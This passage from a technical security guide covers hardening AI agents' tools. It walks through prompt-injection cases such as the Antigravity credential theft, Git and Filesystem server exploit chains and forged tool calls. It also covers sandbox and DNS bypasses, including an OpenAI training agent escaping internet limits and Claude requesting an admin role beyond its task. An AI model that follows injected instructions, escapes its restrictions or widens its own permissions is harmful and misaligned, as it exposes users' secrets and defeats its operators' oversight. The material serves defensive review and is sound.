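`check_payment_page` is a fixed operation. The original calls probably ran a download program from the shell, but an HTTP function can request the page and return the status code without starting any program.

`read_error_log` runs only `tail`, with fixed options. The model chooses a service, and the code looks up the log file. A model that follows hostile instructions can read the wrong one of three logs, but it can't choose another file or add the option that makes `tail` wait indefinitely for new entries.

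`search_error_log` has to accept free text because nobody can list every error message in advance. The separator makes `grep` treat the text as a search term even if it starts with a hyphen. Without it, an attacker could pass an option that makes `grep` read its search terms from another file. The `-F` option turns off regular expressions, so `grep` matches the text literally. The `-m 50` option stops the search after 50 matching lines.

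The helper `run` is also invented. It starts the program without a shell, stops it after five seconds and limits the size of its output. It gives the program a fixed set of environment variables, because some programs take settings from them. Full paths such as `/usr/bin/grep` prevent another program with the same name from running instead. The tools run on the server that holds the logs, so they don't need `ssh`, and their account can read only those three files.

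These precautions matter even though only engineers use the agent, because customers can put text in the logs it reads, for instance by typing into the shop's search box. If that text contains hostile instructions, the agent can misuse only these three tools. The logs may also contain customers' details, so the shop doesn't give the agent a tool that can send data out.

The tools don't cover the remaining 28 calls, including the three that restarted a service. An engineer can run those commands at her own terminal. If restarts become common, the shop could add a fixed operation that restarts one service, using an account that may restart only that service.

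### The dispute over MCP's local transport

The tools described so far take their commands from developers or from the model. MCP also takes commands from configuration. In its local transport, stdio, the client starts the server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. The configuration specifies the program and its arguments.

In April 2026, OX Security showed that MCP's official development kits will start any command in the configuration, and called this a critical flaw in the protocol's design. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the client reports an error, but only after the command has run. OX wanted Anthropic to let developers predefine the permitted commands, or at least require them to set a flag acknowledging the danger.

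Anthropic declined, calling the behavior "expected" and holding developers responsible for checking the input, according to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. In MCP's documentation, *Security Best Practices* similarly describes the transport as "not inherently vulnerable". MCP's *Security Policy* adds that a malicious local server can already run code because the user has started it, and that the transport "is not a sandbox".

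Anthropic is right about the case in which the user writes the configuration. A developer who tells her client to start a program could start the same program from a terminal, so the transport gives her no new power. An allowlist of programs would add little protection, since most local servers are scripts that run under a general program such as Python, and permitting Python permits any script. Flowise's experience with `npx` shows how little a check on the program's name achieves.

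Users often copy their configuration from a website or install a server with one click, so they approve a command that someone else wrote. MCP requires clients with one-click installation to show the complete command, including its arguments, and ask for consent before running it. This helps users reject an obviously dangerous command, but doesn't help them recognize an ordinary command that starts a malicious package. OX reports that it got a harmless test entry into 9 of the 11 server directories it tried.

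In the second case, a remote party can write the configuration. Letta, a platform for building agents, let logged-in users add MCP servers. Its web page offered only remote connections, but its server also accepted local ones. OX changed the request after it left the page and ran a command on Letta's production servers. On LangFlow, another platform, any visitor could obtain a session token and submit a configuration without logging in. OX found more than 915 LangFlow installations reachable from the internet.

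Here the configuration is untrusted input, and the command it contains runs with the platform's privileges. Calling the behavior expected doesn't make these platforms safe, but the immediate mistake was in the platforms. The development kit has no information about whether the operator or a stranger wrote the command it receives, whereas the platform can check where the request came from. The platform can let remote users choose among servers that the operator has already configured, and have its own server reject any local command, whatever options the web page shows.

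A remote attacker can also change the configuration through the agent. Windsurf, a programming environment, let its agent edit the file that lists MCP servers. OX describes an attack in which the user copies a harmless-looking prompt from a website, but the site serves Windsurf different content containing hostile instructions. The agent then adds a server to the file, and Windsurf runs that server's command without asking the user. This resembles the CurXecute attack on Cursor, and the same ban on writing to agent settings would stop it. Windsurf should also show the user the exact command before starting a new server.

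ARMO, also a security company, accepts OX's technical findings but objects to singling out MCP, because code editors, Git and package managers have run commands from configuration files for years. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show the practice is safe. Many of those files arrive with a downloaded project, so a stranger may have written them. Adversa found that a project could include an Aider settings file with a test command, which Aider ran after the user accepted the first edit.

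OX's tests are better evidence than its estimates of scale. OX ran commands on six live platforms, which belonged to companies with paying customers, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. Its reports led to at least ten vulnerability records. OX also counts more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but an installation is exposed only if an outsider can influence the command.

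Those records do support part of OX's argument. When many developers make the same mistake with the same function, its designers can reasonably change the function or warn about it more clearly. A required flag would have shown developers, and anyone reviewing their code, that the next line runs a command. It would not have stopped a platform that deliberately lets users add local servers, because its developers would have set the flag.

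## Limiting the damage when an input check fails

A check on an argument protects one tool against one kind of input. The check may have a bug, like the prefix comparison in the Filesystem server, and even a correct check doesn't protect a file that the agent can reach through another tool. A designer therefore has to judge an agent's tools as a set and limit what an attacker gains when a check fails.

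### The Git server and the Filesystem server

Anthropic's reference Git server lets an agent inspect and change code repositories. The operator starts it with an option naming the one repository it should use. Cyata, which sells security for AI agents, describes three flaws in the server in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server*. An attacker could exploit all three through prompt injection, for example in a project's README file.

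The server never compared the path in a tool call with the operator's option, so the model could use any repository on the machine (CVE-2025-68145). The tool `git_init` could also create a repository in any directory (CVE-2025-68143). By combining these flaws, an attacker could have the model turn a folder of private keys into a repository and read the keys through Git. The third flaw, CVE-2025-68144, was argument injection in the tool that compares versions of a file. It let an attacker overwrite any file the server could write to, usually leaving it empty.

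These flaws could expose or destroy files but not run a program. To run one, the researchers also used the Filesystem server. A Git repository's settings can name a filter, a command that Git runs on a file when someone stages it (marks it for the next commit). The model could create a repository in a directory where the Filesystem server was allowed to write, then use that server to add a filter with the attacker's command to the settings. Git would run the command when the model had the Git server stage a file.

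The researchers had first tried a Git hook, which failed because a hook needs permission to execute and the file-writing tools don't set it. A filter doesn't need that permission, so a reviewer who had tested only hooks would have thought the combination was safe.

In the last steps, both servers worked as designed. The Filesystem server wrote to a permitted directory, and Git ran a filter configured in the repository's settings. The combination was dangerous because one tool could write what the other would execute.

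Cyata first reported the path flaws in June 2025, and Anthropic marked the report as informative the next day. It reopened the case in July, after Cyata added the argument injection and the code execution. The three vulnerability records and a fix followed on 17 December. The Hacker News (2026) reports that version 2025.9.25 fixed the `git_init` flaw and version 2025.12.18 fixed the other two. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) explains that the maintainers removed `git_init` because the server should work only on existing repositories. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* lists another path flaw, in the tool that stages files, which remained until version 2026.1.14. Operators should install that version or a later one.

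Removing `git_init` doesn't fully separate the two servers. The filter attack presumably still works if both use the same existing repository and the Filesystem server is allowed to write to that repository's settings. Cyata advises operators to audit which servers run together. That is practical for the shop's support agent, whose six tools form 15 pairs. But the Git attack needed three tools, and an agent with 100 tools has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Nobody can examine that many combinations, so some restrictions have to apply whichever tools the agent uses.

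### The file that Antigravity protected in only one tool

The November 2025 attack on Google's Antigravity shows how an agent can use one tool to get around a restriction on another. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a user who asks the agent for help with a payment feature and gives it the address of an online guide. The guide contains instructions for AI agents, in one-point type halfway down the page, to provide code samples and credentials from the project, supposedly so that an online tool can draw a diagram of the code.

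The credentials were in a `.env` file, which the user had listed in `.gitignore`, the list of files Git should leave out of the repository. By default, Antigravity's file-reading tools refuse to open any file on that list, so the model printed the file with a terminal command. It then added the credentials to a URL and told a second agent, which controls a browser, to open that URL.

Antigravity restricted the browser to a list of sites, but the default list included webhook.site, a service that logs requests, so the attacker could read the credentials in its logs. The attack worked only if the browser feature was on, but PromptArmor found three other ways to get data out without it.

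No person had to approve any of these steps. Under the recommended settings, which the researchers accepted during installation, the agent decides when to ask for a review. Google had already listed data theft by prompt injection among Antigravity's known issues.

A restriction therefore belongs on the resource it protects. If the operating system denies the agent's account access to `.env`, the file tool and the terminal can't open it, and neither can any tool added later. The same applies to a database table or an internal service. The check in the tool is still useful because it can give a clear error message, but it shouldn't be the only protection.

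Antigravity later gained a terminal sandbox that also blocks commands from reading files listed in `.gitignore`. This closed the gap, but *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, a post by UglyBagOfMostlyWater on Google's developer forum, describes a new problem it caused. Programmers also list installed packages and logs in `.gitignore`, so the sandbox stopped the agent from running the project's own Python. The user's workarounds included emptying `.gitignore`, which removes the protection. The user had also allowed the file tools to read ignored files, so the terminal refused files that those tools would open. A separate list of secret files, applied to all the tools, would work better, and keeping real secrets out of the project would be better still.

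Another flaw in Antigravity shows that the same rule applies to running programs. The product's Secure Mode runs terminal commands in a sandbox and limits their network access. But the agent could start a built-in file search tool before Secure Mode checked anything, according to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*. Researchers at Pillar Security ran their own code by combining an unchecked value in that tool with the agent's ability to create files. They reported the flaw on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it on 28 February. A sandbox around every process the agent started would have contained the search tool too.

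### Four layers of protection

Four kinds of restriction can limit the damage without depending on a tool's input check:

| Layer | What it stops | What can still happen | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for files and processes | Access to anything outside the sandbox | Damage to files inside it, or harmful code that someone later runs outside | Some legitimate programs fail, and security staff may lose sight of what runs inside |
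| Outbound network control | Connections to destinations that nobody approved | Data leaves through an approved destination | Downloads and remote logins may fail |
| Short-lived credentials with narrow scope | Later use of a stolen key, or use on other data | Misuse of the permitted data while the key is valid | Someone has to run a service that issues and renews keys |
| Separate agents for untrusted content and private data | Hostile text reaching the model that holds private data | False information in the first agent's answer | Extra model calls and less detail |

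Suppose a later update to the shop's `search_error_log` leaves out the argument separator, and an attacker uses the omission to try to make `grep` read a file of passwords. The attack still fails because file permissions let the tool's account open only three log files.

### Sandboxes for files and processes

A sandbox limits what a process can read, write and contact, whatever input the model gives it. The code editor Zed uses operating system features to sandbox its agent's commands. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, these commands can write only to the project and a temporary folder by default, and have no network access. They also can't change Git's own files in the project's repository, even if the user approves wider write access. This rule protects the files themselves and would block the filter attack on an existing repository if a sandboxed command attempted the write.

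Zed's default sandbox lets commands read most of the disk, including any keys stored there. The network block keeps those keys from leaving the computer, but if a user approves access to a code-sharing site so that the agent can download a library, the agent can also send the keys to that site. A sandbox for an unattended agent should restrict file reads as well as network access.

Harmful code can also run later, outside the sandbox. Zed gives the example of a Makefile that the agent changes and the programmer later runs in an ordinary terminal. An agent can also create a second repository with its own settings inside the project, and some terminals run Git automatically every time they display a prompt. Zed recommends reviewing changes before committing them, but in this case the review would have to come before the next Git command.

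Zed's sandbox covers only its terminal and web-fetching tools. On Linux, if Zed can't create the sandbox, it may run the command without one and show a warning in the tool's output. A programmer at the keyboard may notice the warning, but an unattended agent should stop rather than run the command unsandboxed.

A virtual machine gives stronger separation because the agent's commands run on their own operating system. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that Claude Cowork uses one because its users, mostly office workers, can't be expected to judge shell commands. The machine contains only the folders the user selects, and an administrator can make a folder read-only or prevent deletion. In the first version, the agent ran inside the machine, so when the machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't even explain the error. Anthropic then moved the agent outside the machine,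 but the code the agent runs still executes inside it.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers outside the virtual machine, since some need to reach programs on the user's computer. Administrators who rely on the virtual machine therefore have to assess each of those servers as they would any other installed software. The virtual machine also hides the agent's work from the monitoring software that companies install on their computers. Anthropic offers activity logs for later inspection, but acknowledges that they don't replace live monitoring.

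Smaller faults matter too, because they encourage people to switch protection off. In an August 2026 forum post, *Running commands causes agent stuck on "Working..." with Sandboxed mode*, an Antigravity user reported that even a one-line command hung in sandboxed mode, and expected the command to work with full access.

### Outbound network control

A sandbox doesn't keep data private if its processes can contact any server. Anthropic tested this in February 2026, when a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Claude's training and the automated checks are designed to catch actions the user didn't want, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outgoing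 traffic and file access would have stopped the attack.

The usual network control is a list of approved domains, but one domain may offer many functions. PromptArmor used Anthropic's own API to move files out of Cowork, as described earlier. Anthropic now treats every entry on such a list as permission to use everything the domain offers. It fixed Cowork with a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only the session token issued to that machine. The proxy has to be inside because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from any other customer's.

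The list also has to cover DNS lookups. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions through a gap in its DNS filtering, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI has since limited lookups to permitted names and added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have been enough to stop the bypass. A tool that contacts three couriers needs to look up only those three names, and one that needs no network should have no DNS access.

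Maintenance connections need the same scrutiny. After an earlier incident in July, OpenAI kept a few for metrics, logging and authentication. It then used AI agents to search for ways out of the environment, and they found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the company's move to offline environments. Most shops will face attackers far less capable than those agents, and a support agent needs access to the order system to be useful. But the finding is a good reason to count the logging service as an outgoing connection.

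Strict network control interferes with some ordinary work. On macOS and Linux, Zed uses a web proxy to limit access to approved hosts. Programs that ignore the proxy, such as SSH, may fail even after the user approves the host. On Windows, Zed's sandbox can only allow all network access or block all of it.

### Credentials that expire and cover little

Keeping credentials out of the sandbox prevents an attacker inside it from stealing them. In Cowork, the user's passwords stay in the computer's key store, and the virtual machine gets a token that has reduced permissions and lasts for one session. The user or the company can cancel the token without changing the user's login.

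A short lifetime limits what a thief can do later with a stolen token, but an attack through an agent may take only seconds, so the token's scope matters more. Suppose the shop issues a token that can read only one customer's orders and expires after 15 minutes. Even before it expires, a thief can't use it to read another customer's orders. The host passes the token directly to `get_order`, and it never appears in text that the model reads.

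Some programs do need a key inside the sandbox, for instance to test code that uses a cloud service. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, recommends keys for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. A thief could still spend up to that limit, and tests on a separate account may miss problems that appear only with real data.

The agent also shouldn't be able to choose its own permissions. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check stopped the change. Running Claude under an account without permission to grant that role would also have stopped it.

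### One agent for the web and another for private data

Splitting the work between two agents breaks up the lethal trifecta. The first agent reads untrusted pages without access to private data, which is handled by a second agent that never sees the pages. The first sends the second only structured facts, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list, because a free-text summary could carry hostile instructions.

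Antigravity also had a separate browser agent, but this offered no protection because the main agent, which had already read both the hostile page and the credentials, told the browser agent which address to open. The separation has to cover both the instructions sent to the web-reading agent and the answers it returns.

The shop could use this arrangement for manuals. When a customer pastes a link, the host sends only that link to a reading agent, which fills in a form with fields such as capacity in liters and warranty in months. The host rejects any value of the wrong type and passes the rest to the support agent. The model that has access to the customer's orders doesn't choose the address or decide when to open it, so it can't use either to send data out. Customers also no longer need to start a new conversation before asking about a manual.

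A hostile page can still supply a false warranty period. Anthropic warns against trusting a sub-agent's answer more than the page it came from just because the company's own agent produced it. The shop also pays for a second model call and loses any fact that the form has no field for.

### What human approval catches

Many agents ask the user before each risky action. Anthropic reported in its article on containment that users approved about 93 percent of these requests in Claude Code, and later put the figure at 97 percent. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless.

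The study mentioned earlier is a more direct test. Only 13.6 percent of its 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command, which replaced one permission request partway through a coding session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic then compared the testers with auto mode, an automated check that it was about to make the default for most Claude Code customers. Anthropic says auto mode has two parts, one that scans what the model reads for signs of prompt injection and one that evaluates each action the model proposes. Auto mode would have blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that a person had approved. People caught only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped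 943.

The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured, and they worked in a prepared environment with none of their own files at risk. They may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because customers who approve less can leave its agents running longer. But the gap is so large that some extra care at work would probably not close it.

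Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a severely harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. The people who chose auto mode may have done different work, and a model graded the harm.

People do say no when a question deserves thought. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. It is therefore better to reserve human approval for a few decisions with large consequences. A sandbox makes many other permission requests unnecessary. Anthropic's sandbox reduced them by 84 percent.

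The program also has to get the user's approval before it acts on anything the user might reject. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws that let Claude Code run code before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, Claude Code ran a command from a downloaded project's settings file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read such settings only after the user accepts.

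### What repeated attempts do to an 11 percent miss rate

An automated check that stops 89 percent of dangerous commands misses 11 percent. If an attacker gets ten independent attempts, the chance that the check stops all of them is 0.89 multiplied by itself ten times:

```text
chance that all ten fail       = 0.89^10     ≈ 0.31
chance that at least one works = 1 − 0.89^10 ≈ 0.69
```

The attacker therefore has about a 69 percent chance of success. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a check that recognizes one command will probably recognize a close copy, but an attacker can counter this by varying the attempts. Claude Code limits the number of attempts by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At the same miss rate, three attempts give the attacker a 30 percent chance of success, and a person makes the next decision. That person may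 be more alert after three warnings, though the study didn't test this.

The miss rate also depends on the test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12 percent of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterward. Anthropic's earlier article reports a miss rate of about 17 percent for a different problem, agents that do more than the user asked.

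### What 720 failed attacks establish

All 720 prompt injection attempts failed in a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The firm used only 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times, with auto mode on.

Ten runs of one scenario are weaker evidence than ten new scenarios. They show whether the model sometimes gives in to that particular attack, since its answers vary from run to run. They reveal little about an attack that uses a different trick. If a fresh attack succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives a rough upper limit for p:

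```text
720 independent attempts: p up to about 0.4 percent
 72 independent attempts: p up to about 4 percent
```

If repeated runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, only the second line would apply. The truth is somewhere between the two lines, and both assume that future attacks resemble the 72 scenarios. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the test, whereas a real attacker can tune them against the model in use. On another company's benchmark, about 0.1 percent of attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded on the first attempt, but 5 to 6 percent succeeded when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts.

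The result is also weak evidence of how well auto mode works. Even with all permission checks off, only 0.09 percent of attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded, so auto mode had almost none left to prevent. The same scenarios were more informative for OpenAI's agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own automated reviewer reduced the attack success rate from 19.03 percent with full access to 5.83 percent. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

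In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than constantly asking a tired user for approval, but he still wants independent confirmation of the injection results. In his example, a malicious package includes instructions for the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download tool looks like ordinary setup but sends out all the data it can find. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

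A sandbox with no secrets and no open network would stop Willison's package from doing much harm, even if both the user and the automated check approved it. Anthropic doesn't claim that auto mode removes the risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Suppose restarts have become common enough that the shop follows that advice and gives the engineers' agent a `restart_service(service)` tool. The tool accepts one of three service names and waits for an engineer to confirm on a separate page. The tool's code writes the text of that page, including how many customers are in the middle of paying, so hostile text in a log can't change what the engineer sees. The account behind the tool can only restart those three services. If the engineer confirms by mistake, some customers have to start their payments again.

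## Carrying out a security review of an agent's tools

The page on which an engineer confirms a restart protects the shop only if the finished code waits for the confirmation every time. A sound design can still have faulty code, so someone has to review the tools before customers use them. The review follows this order:

1. Fix the scope and the attacker.
2. List every tool, parameter, credential and data source.
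3. Trace each parameter to its sinks.
4. Check that each free-form input has a justification and each sink a restriction.
5. Test an isolated copy, first by calling the tools directly and then through the agent.
6. Look for dangerous combinations of tools.
7. Grade the findings.
8. Repair the flaws and test the repairs.
9. Write down which changes will require a new review.

Tracing comes before testing because it shows which inputs are worth trying. The reviewer then calls the tool directly before testing it through the agent, because a model may refuse or alter a test value and so hide a flaw in the tool.

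The documented review that AWS recommends covers much of the inventory, but a reviewer could complete it from a tool's description alone and miss a hidden shell like bytebot's. The NSA's rule on validating arguments gives a standard for judging restrictions, and OWASP's advice on SSRF is a good source of test cases.

### Scope, attacker and inventory

The scope lists the exact build of the agent, its model and instructions, the host's settings, the database roles and the network rules, because a test result applies only to that combination.

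What counts as a flaw depends on the attacker the reviewer assumes. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested MCP servers as an outsider who can send them requests directly. Under that assumption, a tool that runs shell commands for anyone is a serious flaw, even if running commands is its purpose. Sun and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only influence what an agent reads, and they excluded such tools.

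The shop's review covers two attackers, a customer and a stranger whose text the agent reads. It leaves out employees with administrator access, and the reviewer records this exclusion. The reviewer also checks whether the tool servers respond to requests from outside the shop's network. If they do, the review needs to cover Padilla's attacker too.

The inventory of tools should start from the running system. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes MCPInspect, a program that finds a server's tools by reading its source code. MCPInspect cannot extract tools that the code adds in a loop, but the running server will list them when a client requests its tools.

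A review should also test what happens when two tools have the same name. Li and Gao connected the programming environment Cursor to two servers that each offered a tool called `send_email`. Cursor always called the one listed first, even when the model had chosen the other. The company classified this as a functional issue, although it sent the email to the wrong server.

For the support agent, the inventory looks like this:

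| Tool | Value from the model | Sinks | Credential | Who may have written the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_page` | URL | DNS lookup, network request | None | Anyone |
| `track_parcel` | Order number | Database, network request | Database role | The courier |
| `read_attachment` | Reference | Database, file | Database role, read access to uploads | The customer |
| `get_order` | Order number | Database | Database role | The shop, and the customer in delivery notes |
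| `list_recent_orders` | None | Database | Database role | The shop |
| `check_payment_page` | None | Network request to a fixed address | None | The shop |

`track_parcel` belongs in the inventory because it makes a network request, even though its only parameter is an order number. The chat window and the page where staff read old conversations also belong there, since both can load images from external servers.

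### Tracing each parameter

To trace a parameter, the reviewer finds the function that receives it and follows the value through every assignment and function call until it reaches a sink. The reviewer also notes each check and each step that changes the value. This is static analysis, which examines code without running it.

Sun and colleagues built VIPER-MCP to automate the review. Its list of sinks has 93 functions for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python. An alert gives only a file and a line, so a second pass identifies the tool the code belongs to before VIPER-MCP attempts an exploit. In 39,884 repositories, it confirmed 106 new flaws, 67 of which had received vulnerability numbers when the paper appeared.

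Sun and colleagues also compared it with two scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of such flaws:

| System | Main evidence | Vulnerable servers missed | Clean servers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | Code, then an attack through an agent | 10 (7.7%) | 0 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | Probes of the running server | 83 (63.8%) | 56 (43.1%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | Mainly tool descriptions | 95 (73.1%) | 32 (24.6%) |

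Cisco's high miss rate is unsurprising because most of these flaws are in the code between a parameter and its sink and don't show in the tool's description.

The comparison is biased toward VIPER-MCP, however, because VIPER-MCP had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If it caught all of those again, its 10 misses were among the other 63 servers, a miss rate of 15.9 percent. That is still well below the other two scanners' overall rates, but a fair comparison would need their results on the same 63 servers.

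Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to kinds of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't cover, such as SQL injection, so a clean result is no evidence that a database tool is safe. VIPER-MCP also doesn't look for authorization errors. For example, `get_order` could return a neighbor's order even if it passes the order number to the database safely, as a parameter of a fixed query. A reviewer has to find that flaw by checking whose records each query can return.

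Someone also needs to check the alerts by hand. MCPInspect relies on the default rules of Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns. Li and Gao checked 41 of the 377 servers it had flagged in one registry and confirmed that 37 were vulnerable. Because the sample is small, the true share of flagged servers that are vulnerable could plausibly be anywhere from about 77 to 96 percent. The check also doesn't show how many vulnerable servers MCPInspect missed.

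Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, got a much worse result for command injection. Only 7 of 42 alerts were real, compared with 33 of 42 for servers that pass a caller's login token on to another service. A simple pattern can recognize the token, but detecting command injection requires tracing where a string ends up. The two studies also used different standards of proof. Li and Gao confirmed an alert if a parameter reached the risky function without validation, whereas Kraishan counted every undecidable case as a false alarm.

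After completing the traces, the reviewer applies the justification test to each free-form input. The reviewer also verifies that each sink has the technical checks required for its type, and that each check is in the right place in the code.

Source code doesn't show what a database account is allowed to do or where a machine can connect. The reviewer therefore tests both by logging in with the tool's database account to try a forbidden query and by attempting a forbidden connection from the tool's machine.

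### Calling the tools directly

The tests run on an isolated copy because even starting a server can be dangerous. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) points out that the scanner mcp-scan has to launch a server to examine it, so malicious startup code runs before the scan finishes.

The shop's copy has the same code, database roles and network rules as the real system, but its customers are invented and it cannot reach real services. Programs that only record incoming requests stand in for the internal services. The reviewer also plants fake secrets, each a unique string, then searches for them in replies, logs and outgoing requests.

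*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) automates direct tests by fuzzing, or running a program on many generated inputs. Ordinary fuzzing looks for crashes, but a file tool can return the wrong file without crashing. ToFu therefore uses each tool's description to work out what a parameter means. If a string is described as a path within the workspace, for example, the tool shouldn't open files outside it.

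ToFu has 74 checks. A language model reads the tool's description, selects the checks that fit and writes the first inputs. Another program then varies the inputs for 60 seconds per tool and keeps any that reach new parts of the code. Where possible, ToFu records the files, programs and network connections that the tool opens. Otherwise, it checks whether the tool accepted an input that it should have rejected. The language model doesn't judge the results, so it can't wrongly conclude that a tool is vulnerable.

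In October 2026, Ananto and colleagues reported on 273 open-source MCP servers. ToFu produced 508 candidate flaws. Their manual review rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 flaws in 118 servers:

| Class | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Output that repeats an input without making it safe to display | 115 |
| Path traversal | 64 |
| Log injection | 58 |
| SSRF | 7 |
| Exfiltration | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
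| Leftover temporary file | 1 |

Unsafe output matters mainly if a browser or another program later treats it as code. Log injection lets an attacker forge a log entry, for example by including a line break in the input. These two classes account for 173 of the 253 flaws, so the total gives an exaggerated impression of how many servers an attacker could take over. The 64 path traversal flaws are more worrying because many of these servers can read private files.

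A reviewer without a fuzzer can cover a narrow tool with a short list of input values, writing down the expected result before each call. For `get_order`, the list includes the test customer's own order number, another customer's order number, one that doesn't exist, a negative number and one too large for the database. Every call except the first should return the same short refusal.

### Testing through the agent

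Testing through the agent shows whether an attacker's text can reach a flaw, and whether the host's rules and confirmation pages work. For example, VIPER-MCP writes four versions of a request, each with a different pretext, and monitors what reaches the sink. It rewrites the pretext if the agent picks the wrong tool, and changes the value if the agent picks the right tool but the value doesn't get through. Sun and colleagues counted a flaw among the 106 only after observing an actual effect.

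During these tests, agents often corrected a suspicious argument before sending it, as with lanhu-mcp. These corrections are not a reliable defense, because persistent attacks got past them. Sun and colleagues also attacked agents running five different models. With GPT-5.4-mini writing the attacks, they triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of the 130 servers with each model.

The choice of model to write the attacks mattered far more. With Claude Haiku 4.5, at most 2 servers failed the test, because the model refused to write most of the attacks. A reviewer who saw only the final count might have concluded that the other 128 servers were safe. The record should therefore include how many attacks reached a tool.

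Ananto and colleagues found an attack that gives the model no chance to correct a tool call's arguments. A host recognizes a tool call by its format, so an attacker who knows the format can write out a complete call and ask the model to repeat the text exactly. When the model does so, the host treats the copy as a real call and runs it with the attacker's arguments. The attack worked in six frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and CrewAI.

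If calling a tool directly exposes a flaw, that flaw is still a valid finding even if the agent refuses every test request. The refusals may make it less urgent to fix, but the next model used in the agent may not refuse the same requests.

### Evidence from live servers

An isolated copy may differ from the deployed system, so an operator may also want to test the live service, with its owner's permission and without reading real customers' data. Padilla's scan shows what such tests can find and how weak some of their evidence is.

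Padilla searched eleven sources, including package registries and internet scanning services, in four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026. This produced 640 active MCP servers, 414 of which went through the full tests. The scanner has 34 modules, 13 that examine a server's definitions and 21 that send it requests. Padilla left out attacks meant to overload a server. The classes below come from a "top 10" that Padilla drew up, which has no connection with OWASP:

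| Class | Servers flagged, out of 414 |
|---|---|
| Weak or missing authentication | 380 |
| Accepts malformed protocol messages | 52 |
| Tool poisoning (hostile instructions in tool definitions) | 47 |
| Command injection | 38 |
| Input that bypasses the schema | 31 |
| SSRF | 29 |
| Manipulated resource addresses | 24 |
| Prompt injection through tool output | 22 |
| Exposed access tokens | 18 |
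| Supply chain warning signs | 14 |

A server can appear in several rows. Padilla, who calls the counts estimates, checked only the higher-confidence findings by hand and found 68 reportable flaws.

Of the 414 servers, 380 lacked OAuth, a standard for logging in and granting access, but some of those had API keys or fixed tokens. Padilla also excluded servers that rejected the test messages, so well-protected servers were less likely to be counted. In the one run that recorded whether anyone could call tools without a credential, 106 of 464 servers (23%) allowed it. That is a serious problem, but the share is much smaller than the 92% that lacked OAuth.

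There was fairly strong evidence of a flaw in lectorium-corpus-mcp, a document search server. An altered search term produced a far larger response than a normal one, as would happen if SQL injection removed the search condition. The maintainer has released a patch.

The timing evidence against another server, epwforge, is less conclusive. When Padilla asked its URL tool for the cloud metadata address, the reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for another request. Padilla inferred that the tool could reach the metadata service and therefore its credentials. The delay suggests that the tool tried to connect instead of refusing the address, but the attempt may not have succeeded, because a metadata service normally answers almost at once and an unanswered connection also causes a long wait. The paper also describes the comparison request inconsistently, as harmless in one place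 and as addressed to an unreachable destination in another.

Padilla chose not to read the reply, which protected any credentials in it but left the question unanswered. In an isolated copy of the system, the reviewer can run a program at the forbidden address that records incoming requests. A recorded request shows that the tool reached the address, so the reviewer doesn't have to infer this from timing.

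Padilla also built the scanner, ran it and judged the findings alone. The paper acknowledges the risk of confirmation bias but doesn't measure how often each module is right. When the paper appeared, 49 of the 68 flaws were still confidential, so outsiders could check only the other 19.

### Why the rates are not comparable

These studies examined different servers and counted different things:

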